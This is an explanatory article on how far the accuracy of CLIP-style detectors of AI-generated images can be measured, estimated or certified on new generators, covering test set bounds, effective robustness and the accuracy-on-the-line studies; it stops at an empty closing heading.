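# Certifying the accuracy of pretrained vision-language models on unseen data

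## What would it mean to certify accuracy on data that does not exist yet?

Detectors of AI-generated images classify a picture as real or as the output of an image generator such as Stable Diffusion or GPT Image. Developers train a detector on images from the generators they have, but within a year its users are also running it on images from generators released after training ended. Accuracy can fall a long way in that time. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran UnivFD, a detector from 2023, on eight collections of images from recent generators. Its mean AUC (the chance that it scores a random generated image above a random real one) was 43.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

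This problem is called distribution shift, a change from one source of data to another, and it affects more than detectors. A tumour tissue classifier may be given slides from a new hospital, and a wildlife classifier may be given photographs from cameras in new places. Vision-language models, which developers pretrain on very large collections of images paired with text, often stay accurate on images unlike those in the benchmark used to compare them, so they are a natural base for a detector that must stay accurate over time. A platform that buys such a detector would like a promise in advance, for instance that it will correctly classify at least 90% of the images from next year's generator. Certifying accuracy means making that promise and stating both its assumptions and the probability that it is wrong.

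### How a model trained on captions becomes a detector

CLIP is the best-known vision-language model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, without supplying a list of categories. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two lists point in the same direction) between every image and every caption. The step then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones.

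This makes zero-shot classification possible, meaning classification without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture. The program computes the picture's similarity to each sentence, multiplies it by a scale factor fixed in training, converts the results into probabilities and picks the most probable class. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of object photographs, the best CLIP model got 76.2% right. This matched the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images, though CLIP used none of them. The wording also matters a good deal, and averaging the vectors of 80 different phrasings added 3.5 points over a single default phrase. Zero-shot CLIP was weak on specialised tasks such as spotting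 tumours or counting objects, and there was no particular reason to expect it to be good at spotting generated images.

For detection, the two sentences can be "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". If *z* is the image's feature vector and *g* and *r* are the two text vectors, all scaled to length one, the image is closer to the first sentence exactly when *z* · (*g* − *r*) is above zero. The pair of sentences therefore defines a direction in feature space, and the detector's score is the image's position along it. Xu and colleagues tried this pair on 24 test collections. The mean AUC was 55.7% with CLIP and 95.7% with PE, a newer vision-language model. Measuring accuracy, unlike AUC, also requires a threshold above which the detector calls an image generated. For the fuller version of their method, they chose the threshold using 10,000 labelled images, half of them generated.

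A linear probe has the same form, *z* · *w* + *b* > 0, but the developer fits the direction *w* and the offset *b* to labelled examples, usually by logistic regression, and leaves the encoder frozen. Across 20 datasets, Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP about as accurate as a probe with four labelled examples per class. With all the labels, the probe was better on most datasets, typically by 10 to 25 points. However, the probe depends on whatever separates the classes in its training set. One of the probes in Xu and colleagues' comparison had about 320,000 training images, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the only generator. The fitting procedure can't distinguish a trace of image generation in general from a quirk of that one model.

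Other vision-language models answer in text, so one can ask them directly whether an image is real. The instruction in *Fake-HR1* (2026) includes the line "Inspect the image and decide if it is real or fake." In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose models the same request for a verdict and called an image fake when the resulting probability passed 0.5. This practice is not always fully zero-shot. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) describes choosing among six system prompts and seven phrasings of the question by their accuracy on 2,500 labelled images, so labels from particular generators influenced the detector even though the model's weights did not change.

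### Three ways the data can change

In statistics, a data source is a joint distribution of images and labels, which fixes how often each kind of image appears with each label. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data or from another source used as the reference. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source, and how it differs matters as much as whether it does. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluates each model on one ID and one OOD test set. Such comparisons underlie effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy would predict.

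In covariate shift, the images change but the right label for any given image stays the same, as when photographs are saved in a different file format. Xu and colleagues saved 80 photographs in 133 combinations of size and compression. Every copy was still a real photograph, but the copies' scores along the two-sentence direction differed from those of the reference format by 0.91 standard deviations (root mean square). In many training sets, the real images are mostly JPEG files and the generated ones mostly PNG, so a detector can end up distinguishing file formats instead of real and generated images.

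Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the images within each class look as they did before. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call it prior probability shift and list half a dozen other names. A detector that labels 2% of real images as generated (its false alarm rate) and 8% of generated images as real (its miss rate) is 95% accurate on an even mix. If nine images in ten are generated, the same detector's accuracy drops to 92.6%, and if one in a hundred is, it rises to 97.9%. The test set of Deshmukh and colleagues has 79 fake images and 21 real ones, so a program that always answers "fake" scores 79%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 21%. A single accuracy figure therefore means little without the proportions of real and generated images in the test set.

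Concept shift changes the relation between image and label. Phones now apply AI edits to otherwise real photographs, and if a platform counts such pictures as real one year and as generated the next, the correct label for the same file changes. The relation can also change while the definition stays the same. Once a generator can imitate careless phone snapshots, a picture that looks like one is no longer almost certain to be real.

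A new generator does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It changes what generated images look like, which rules out pure label shift. It is covariate shift only if the old way of telling real from generated images is still correct for the new ones, which is uncertain. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which the images stay exactly the same but every label flips. Given only the new images, no method can detect this change or adapt to it.

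### What an ordinary test set certifies

Suppose a detector labels 1,900 of 2,000 test images from one source correctly. Each image is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with an unknown probability *p*, the detector's true accuracy on that source, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every *p* for which a result of 1,900 or more and a result of 1,900 or fewer each have at least a 2.5% chance. Here that is roughly 94 to 96%. The 95% level describes the procedure. If many people drew their own test sets and computed the interval, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

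*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the one-sided version the test set bound and shows that it holds for any classifier and any data source. If a classifier makes no errors on *m* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate is at most ln(1/δ)/*m*. For 2,000 images and δ = 5%, that is 0.15%. The bound is much weaker for small test sets. A detector with no false alarms on 21 real photographs, the number in Deshmukh and colleagues' set, could still have a false alarm rate of 14% at the same δ.

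The bound has two conditions. First, the test images must be independent draws from the source, which Langford describes as the only assumption in his model that nobody can verify. Ten variations on one prompt are not ten independent images. Second, the developer must fix the detector before seeing the test labels, including its threshold and, for a text-answering model, the wording of the question. Images used to choose a prompt therefore cannot be used to certify the result.

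The larger restriction is that the interval applies only to "that source". Suppose half of the 2,000 images are generated, 200 from each of five generators, and the 100 errors are 20 false alarms and 80 misses. All 80 misses could fall on one generator. The detector would then miss 40% of that generator's images while its overall accuracy stayed at 95%, and the interval would still be valid because it describes the mixture. Two million more images from the same five generators would shrink the interval to almost nothing, but the calculation would still give no bound for a sixth.

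### Measurement, estimate and certificate

Discussions of unseen data often confuse claims that rest on different evidence. One such claim is a measurement, which is the result on a labelled test set. For example, a detector might correctly classify 870 of 1,000 images from a new generator. As a description of those 1,000 images, this result assumes only that the labels are correct. A binomial confidence interval extends it to other images made in the same way by the same generator.

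An estimate is a predicted accuracy on data whose labels nobody has checked. It might be based on how confident the detector is on the new images, or on a trend across earlier test sets. Estimates come with no stated limit on how wrong they can be, though they may be close many times in a row and a user may reasonably rely on them.

A certificate is a bound on error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. The test set bound is a certificate for a source that the tester has sampled. Miller and colleagues describe another type, from the theory of learning across distributions, in which the difference between a model's accuracies on two sources is at most a distance between the sources. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. If the total variation distance between the old and new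 sources of labelled images were known to be 0.03, an accuracy of 95% on the old source would guarantee at least 92% on the new one, but the guarantee could fail if the true distance were larger.

The claim that a "detector generalises to unseen generators" is normally based on a measurement on generators that already existed and that the researchers picked. Readers mistake it for an estimate of how the detector will perform on the next generator, and a buyer may well take it as a certificate.

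### Three meanings of "unseen"

The word "unseen" has a similar problem. It can mean new images from a known source, such as new Stable Diffusion 1.4 images for a detector trained on other images from that model. It can also mean a new source that someone can already sample, such as a generator released last week. Detection has an advantage over most classification tasks here, because whoever prompts the generator for 1,000 images knows the correct label of every one. But those images reflect the tester's own prompts and settings. The images people post online from the same generator are a different source, which a tester can collect but usually cannot label with certainty. Finally, "unseen" can mean a source that does not exist yet, such as next year's generator, from which no images can be collected.

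| What is unseen | Measurement | Estimate | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from a known source | Yes, on held-out labelled images | Possible, seldom needed | Yes, if the draws are independent |
| A new source that can be sampled | Yes, once the sample has labels | Yes, even without labels | Conceivable from a labelled sample; without labels, only under an assumption about the shift |
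| A source that does not exist yet | No | Only from results on earlier sources | Only under an assumption that ties the future source to earlier ones |

Images from a generator can be absent from the detector's own training data but present in the data used to pretrain its encoder. The pretraining data of an encoder trained in 2025 may include millions of generated images from the web, some with captions identifying them as generated. Xu and colleagues suggest greater exposure to such images as one possible explanation for the gap between CLIP and PE. Next year's generator will be new to both the detector and its encoder, so a test of a recent encoder on older generators may be easier than the task the detector will actually face.

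## How is the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data measured?

The most direct way to measure how much accuracy a model loses when the data source changes is to test it on two labelled sets, one from each source, and subtract one accuracy from the other. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built a new ImageNet test set, repeating the original makers' procedure to try to make the new source identical to the old one, but the models they tested still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy.

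### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet's creators gathered photographs from sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select the ones that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues collected new Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and showed workers grids of 48 images, with instructions modelled on the originals. At least ten workers saw each image. The share of them who selected it is the image's selection frequency, which is high when the image plainly shows the object. The grids also contained images from the original test set, so the researchers could match the two sets on selection frequency within each class. They sampled ten images for each of 1,000 classes and removed wrong labels by hand. The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNet-V2.

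The best model on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance can't explain drops of this size, because a 95% interval for 10,000 images extends at most one point either way. Newer models tended to lose slightly less than older ones, and each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.11 extra points on the new one. If years of tuning against the same test images had inflated the original scores, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this check would miss tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount. Their leading explanation for the drops was that the new images were a little harder, because of small differences in how workers had picked them.

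To see how much the choice of images affected accuracy, the researchers drew two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates. One contained images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and average accuracy on it was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other contained the ten images in each class that workers had selected most often, and average accuracy on it was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On ImageNet-V2, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets.

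Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the small number of workers per image. An image that 70% of all workers would select has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine votes out of ten. Flickr has many such images, whereas ImageNet's makers had already removed most of them from the original set. A Flickr image with nine votes is therefore more likely than its ImageNet counterpart to have received them by chance, so matching the two sets on votes leaves the new one harder. When they showed each image to 40 new workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. When someone tests a detector on a new generator, the measured drop also depends on similar choices,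 such as which prompts to use and which botched pictures to discard.

### Why the drop alone misleads

Even a carefully measured drop in accuracy is a poor basis for comparing models. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two imaginary models. When the data source changes, the first falls from 80% to 75% and the second from 90% to 76%. The first model ranks higher if the measure is the drop, since it lost 5 points and the second lost 14. The second ranks higher on OOD accuracy, but its lead has shrunk from 10 points to 1.

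Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes. On the new test set, the best model's accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a simple older method's fell 12.5 points, from 85.6% to 73.1%. Models with similar accuracy on the old set generally lost similar amounts, whatever their design. The best model's small drop is therefore about what one would expect from any model that scored 98%, and it doesn't show that the newer design made the model robust.

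Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness, which compares a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy with the usual OOD accuracy of models that have the same in-distribution (ID) accuracy.

### Fitting the line

Finding the usual level takes a large collection of models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose two labelled test sets with the same classes, one ID and one OOD.
2. Measure every model on both sets, which gives one point per model in a scatter plot.
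3. Rescale both accuracies with the logit function, logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
4. Fit a straight line to the rescaled points of ordinary models.
5. Convert the line's prediction for the model of interest back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's measured OOD accuracy.

Accuracies are rescaled because they can't go below 0% or above 100%, while a straight line can. Recht and colleagues' unscaled line for CIFAR-10 was *new* = 1.69 × *old* − 72.7%. It fits good models well but predicts 0% new accuracy for a model with 43% old accuracy, when random guessing would get 10%. The logit stretches the scale near both ends, so the distance from 90% to 99% is about the same as from 50% to 90%. Miller and colleagues instead use the probit (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which has a very similar shape.

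If *w* is the slope of the fitted line, *b* its offset and expit the inverse of the logit, the formula is

effective robustness = acc_ood − expit(*w* · logit(acc_id) + *b*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *w* = 0.95, *b* = −0.55, and a model has an ID accuracy of 76%. The logit of 0.76 is about 1.153, so the line gives 0.95 × 1.153 − 0.55 ≈ 0.545, which corresponds to a predicted OOD accuracy of expit(0.545), or about 63.3%. If the model's measured OOD accuracy is 70%, its effective robustness is 6.7 points. Its accuracy still fell by 6 points when the data source changed, but a typical model with the same ID accuracy would have lost nearly 13.

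The baseline depends on which models count as ordinary. Taori and colleagues set it using 78 networks trained on ImageNet alone, without any technique meant to add robustness, and compared the rest of their 204 models with it. Most of the robustness techniques then in use left a model on or near the baseline. The main exceptions were models trained on far more data, and they did not gain much either. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the baseline, and one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below it.

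Effective robustness can also go up while a model gets worse, so OOD accuracy is the first figure for a buyer to check. On one of Taori and colleagues' tests of whether models stay correct across neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a classifier) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For ResNet-50 networks, however, this training lowered OOD accuracy by 8.5 points on average. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model with random guessing has the same effect. On the illustrative line above, a typical model with 95% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy of 90.4%. If it guesses among 1,000 classes on half of the images, its ID accuracy falls to about 48% and its OOD accuracy to about 45%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 34.5% at that ID accuracy, so the model now has an effective robustness of almost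 11 points.

### How closely models follow the line

To find out how common these lines are, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and ran over 100,000 evaluations. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy across models that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point is on the line.

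| Change of source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018 (FMoW-WILDS) | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these because the shift was not a by-product of rebuilding a benchmark. The out-of-distribution (OOD) images come from later years, and the OOD score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. In-distribution (ID) accuracy still predicts that score closely.

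On CIFAR-10, training a network for longer, changing its size or giving it between 1% and 80% of the training images moved it along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for several of these shifts, every model trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone has an OOD accuracy within one point of the line. If they are right, a developer facing one of these shifts can pick the model with the best ID accuracy.

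Pretraining complicates this. The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet by continuing their training on the ID data. The results stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images but formed a different line for the wildlife cameras. ImageNet networks that classified CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10 also fell off the usual line, and their accuracies on the old and new sets were closer together. Two zero-shot CLIP models were slightly above the usual line.

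### Why the points should form a line

The general theory of distribution shift does not predict such a regular, linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy. Bounds such as the one based on total variation only keep OOD accuracy within a usually wide band around ID accuracy, so the linear relationship needs a more specific explanation.

Recht and colleagues sketch a theory in which every image has a difficulty and every model has a skill. A model of skill *s* classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)). Probit rescaling turns this into (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is linear in *s*. The same holds for a second test set with its own μ and σ, so the two rescaled accuracies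 are linear functions of each other. This result depends on all models sharing one scale of difficulty. If a picture is hard for one family of models and easy for another, a single skill number can't describe both families.

Miller and colleagues prove a related result for a task with two classes, which is closer to the case of a detector. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An image is a list of *d* numbers, normally distributed around the point *y***μ** with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights **θ** predicts +1 when **θ** · *x* is positive, and its accuracy is Φ(**θ** · **μ** / (σ‖**θ**‖)). The new source multiplies **μ** by a factor α, adds a step of length β in a random direction **Δ**, and multiplies the spread by γ. Substituting these values gives

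Φ⁻¹(acc_ood) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_id) + (β/(γσ)) · cos(**θ**, **Δ**).

The α/γ term is a straight line that is the same for every classifier. The cosine term depends on the classifier, but it is close to zero in a space with many dimensions, because a random direction there is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. For example, if α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1, σ = 1 and *d* = 100,000, a classifier with 90% ID accuracy has an OOD accuracy between 81.4 and 81.6% with at least 95% probability. If *d* is 10 instead, the theorem's range is 68 to 91%, which is too wide for the line to be useful.

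The theorem requires **Δ** to be independent of **θ**, meaning that the shift is unrelated to the particular classifier. An adversary who knows the classifiers can break this condition by choosing a shift direction that hurts some far more than others. For example, a company might tune its image generator until the published detectors accept its pictures. Pretraining can also break the condition, but in a way that improves accuracy, because the pretraining data may contain information about the shift. Pretrained models can therefore end up above the line.

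In the theorem, the noise is the same in all directions before and after the shift. If the original data vary much more in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise to all of them, the theory no longer predicts a line. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and found an R² of 0.44 with equal noise in all directions, compared with 0.93 with noise that had the same covariance as the images. This supports the theory's account of covariance. The theory doesn't explain why a shift as complex as the change in satellite images over several years should produce a line, and Miller and colleagues present it as a starting point.

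### Shifts without a line

In the same study, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy fails most clearly on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients. The model must decide whether a small patch contains tumour, and the OOD images come from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance for two classes) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Randomly altering the training images (data augmentation) reduced the variation considerably.

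One suspected cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set has fewer independent cases than it has patches. When Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by building test sets from many altered copies of a few images, OOD accuracy became much more variable. Detection may well resemble Camelyon17 more than ImageNet-V2, because it also has two classes and all the images from one generator may share the same traces, much as slides from one laboratory share a stain.

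Other pairs of test sets give other patterns. Between sketches and photographs, for example, the plotted points can form a nearly vertical line, with models of similar ID accuracy spread over a wide range of OOD accuracy. The correlation can even be negative, so that the model with the best ID score is a bad choice for the new source. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced a negative correlation by combining label noise (wrong labels in the training data) with a spurious feature, which goes along with the label in the training data but has no lasting connection to it.

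One experiment used satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the label, and labels were corrupted with probability 0.5. More than 400 models were trained and then tested on images without the artificial link to region. Among models that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The correlation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

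To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on incidental details of that one image, so it puts small weights on many features that are irrelevant to the task. These weights do little harm on ID images, where the features affect the score in different directions, but their effects add up when a shift moves many of the features the same way. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of +1, where anything above zero means "generated", and has 250 irrelevant features with a weight of 0.01 each. If the new source moves each of those features by 0.5 in the unfavourable direction, the score falls by 250 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.25, to −0.25, and the image is no longer classified as generated. Sanyal and colleagues prove more generally that a linear classifier's probability of error approaches 1 as the number of such features grows. In their simulations with label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy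 but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise.

A detector's training data could easily contain both a spurious feature and label noise. The common split between JPEG and PNG files is one such feature. Labels become noisy when "real" photographs collected from the web include unnoticed generated pictures. The noise level would probably be well below the 50% in the satellite experiment, so it is uncertain how far that result applies to detectors.

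### Separate lines for vision-language models

Different families of models can follow different lines. *LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) compared 36 vision-only models, trained on ImageNet's labels, with 39 vision-language models. It used ImageNet as the reference set for all of them, although ImageNet may not resemble the data that a model such as CLIP was trained on. A single line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fit all 75 models well, with an R² of 0.962. R² fell to 0.020 on ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions such as drawings, and to 0.273 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings.

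A vision-only ResNet-50 was 73.3% accurate on ImageNet and 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R. A CLIP model with a similar image network was 57.9% and 56.2% accurate. A line fitted to vision-only models would badly underestimate CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R, and a single line fitted to both families would not describe either one well.

R² was lowest, at 0.009, on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. When Taori and colleagues plotted their models' accuracy on it, models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance, and above that level accuracy rose steeply. The curve bends there because ResNet-50 was used as the filter. A benchmark that keeps only the generated images missed by one well-known detector would have the same problem, and would make that detector and similar ones look especially bad.

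Shi and colleagues propose replacing ID accuracy with a measure of how bad a model's mistakes are. They use WordNet, a hierarchical database of words, to find the lowest category that contains both the right answer and the model's wrong one, called their lowest common ancestor (LCA). For a cat, "dog" is a better mistake than "car" because cats and dogs share a closer common ancestor. The average distance to that ancestor on ImageNet, the LCA distance, predicted OOD accuracy across both families, with R² between 0.70 and 0.92 on the four harder test sets. On ImageNet-V2 it did worse than plain accuracy, with an R² of 0.339. Shi and colleagues suggest that LCA distance can predict OOD accuracy because a model that mistakes an ostrich for a crane has probably learned about necks and legs, whereas one that mistakes it for a lion may have learned about grass.

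The idea doesn't obviously transfer to detectors. They have only two labels, real and generated, so no mistake is nearer or farther than another in a label hierarchy.

### Do benchmarks with a line test the right thing?

Researchers had developed many training methods for domain generalisation, the task of learning from some sources to perform well on others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of them. The lines helped to explain this result. One interpretation is that spurious features do less harm in practice than people feared.

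Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, and then labels any animal on grass a cow. If cows in the OOD test set also tend to stand on grass, only slightly less often, relying on the grass still improves the score, so ID and OOD accuracy rise together. A close linear fit between the two may therefore mean only that the misleading clue is still mostly present in the test set.

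Suppose a detector is trained on data where 90% of the generated images are PNG files and 90% of the real ones are JPEG. The rule "PNG means generated" is 90% accurate on this data. It is still 70% accurate on a new set where both proportions are 70%, so a detector that partly relies on it will seem to have learned something useful. If a platform converts every upload to JPEG, the rule labels every image real and is right only half the time on an even mix, which would expose the problem that the earlier tests missed.

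In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals whether a model depends on spurious features. Under those conditions, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, but in most of the leading benchmarks they do. The paper recommends better tests, such as data from before and after a pandemic or another real event that changed correlations in the data.

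This criticism depends on how a benchmark is used. Later satellite images are a good test of accuracy on later satellite images, whether or not the scores fall on a line. The criticism applies when someone cites a high score on such a benchmark as evidence that a model would stay accurate if a misleading clue disappeared. Claims that a detector "generalises" often imply something similar, since a new generator or upload process can suddenly remove a clue.

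A close linear fit between ID and OOD accuracy can also hide failures within a test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a program to search standard OOD test sets for groups of images on which higher ID accuracy predicts *lower* OOD accuracy. Some of these groups made up more than half of the set. Suppose a stronger model scores 80% on one half of a test set, where a weaker model scores 60%, but only 60% on the other half, where the weaker model scores 70%. Overall accuracy still rises from 65% to 70%, so a plot of overall accuracy would hide the decline on the second half.

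This kind of search will find a subset in almost any data, because one can always collect the images that the better models happened to miss. The subsets here are more convincing evidence because, according to the researchers, their images share recognisable content. In a detection benchmark, the images from each generator form a natural subset, so no search is needed. Plotting each generator separately would show whether better average accuracy comes with worse accuracy on one of them.

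### One line for each pair of test sets

When models' accuracies on two test sets do fall on a line, its slope and offset are specific to that pair of test sets. Recht and colleagues built three versions of a new ImageNet test set from the same Flickr photographs and the same workers' votes, and the models' accuracies followed a line on all three. Yet average accuracy changed by −11.8 points on one version, −3.2 on another and +2.1 on the third. These differences could not have been predicted from the original test scores alone.

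Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect lines for shifts similar to one where a line has already been seen. That would help in choosing between detectors, because the one with the best ID accuracy would probably also be the best on the next generator, but it would not show how accurate that detector would be. Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the accuracy line does not help to estimate OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data, and they look for a substitute in how often models agree with each other.

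To fit the line for a new generator, a tester would have to run a few dozen detectors on labelled images from it. The tester could use those same images to measure the detector of interest directly, so the line would save work only for detectors that come later. The tester could predict their accuracy on that generator from their ID accuracy, but only if they followed the same trend, and a detector built on a new vision-language model might not.

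## Are CLIP-style models robust to new data, or have they seen data like it?

CLIP and similar models do not follow the trend of ordinary ImageNet models, and researchers have disagreed about why. Pretraining may give these models features that still work on unfamiliar kinds of image. Or CLIP's web data may already have contained many pictures like the test images, which would then be unfamiliar only to models trained on ImageNet. The difference matters to someone buying a detector, because general robustness might extend to images from next year's generator, while robustness that comes from having seen similar images may not extend beyond the kinds of image in the pretraining data.

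### The 2021 result

Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet in natural ways, including ImageNet-V2, sketches, artistic renditions, household objects in odd positions and video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these collections as on ImageNet itself. The CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these collections by up to 75%. For example, if an ordinary model fell from 76% to 44%, a model with a gap 75% smaller would fall only to 68%. This was a large improvement, because most earlier techniques for adding robustness had barely raised accuracy on such images beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy would predict.

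One possible reason was that zero-shot CLIP had not been fitted to ImageNet, so it could not have learned patterns that hold only there. To check this, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven other collections fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had followed ImageNet's collection procedure, and fell by 4.7 points on the renditions and 3.8 points on the household objects. Most of the effective robustness disappeared, although the encoder was the same.

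Part of that loss follows from the definition of effective robustness, which falls whenever ID accuracy rises and OOD accuracy does not. But a classifier fitted to only 16 labelled images per class matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and was still less robust. Fitting to ImageNet can therefore reduce robustness even without raising ImageNet accuracy. This doesn't explain why zero-shot CLIP was robust, and Radford and colleagues left open whether the cause was the data, the captions or the zero-shot method.

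### Captions, or the images that came with them?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used at test time, and CLIP's contrastive objective, meaning its training on matched and mismatched pairs. Earlier work had already addressed the number of images by showing that training on a random fraction of a dataset moves a model along the line, not off it.

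To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, the researchers needed one set of images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they looked there for the original titles, descriptions and tags. They recovered text for 463,622 training images, and the text included the class name for 94% of them. They then trained two networks on the same images, one with the captions, as in CLIP, and the other with the class labels.

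The CLIP-style network trained on captions reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the network trained on labels reached 48.7%, but both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Replacing each caption with "A photo of a" and the class name raised the CLIP-style network's accuracy to 50.5% but did not make it more robust. Starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, also improved accuracy without changing effective robustness.

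In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the more varied images but removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on it lie above the ImageNet line. They started with a network pretrained on the images without any text. To teach it the ImageNet classes, they searched the captions for class names and kept the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one. The network reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions, and its effective robustness was also similar.

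The last two candidates did no better. In over a hundred trials with different test sentences, some wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, which mixing in random guesses would also do. Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no robustness. Language therefore helps indirectly, by letting developers train on varied web images without sorting them into classes.

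The controls are convincing for the models that Fang and colleagues trained, though these were much less accurate than the best CLIP model. The researchers could not repeat the experiment on OpenAI's training data, which are proprietary. They also call the helpful data "more diverse" without measuring diversity, so the phrase could describe a dataset with more varied photographs or one that happened to contain thousands of sketches.

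### Effective robustness with two familiar test sets

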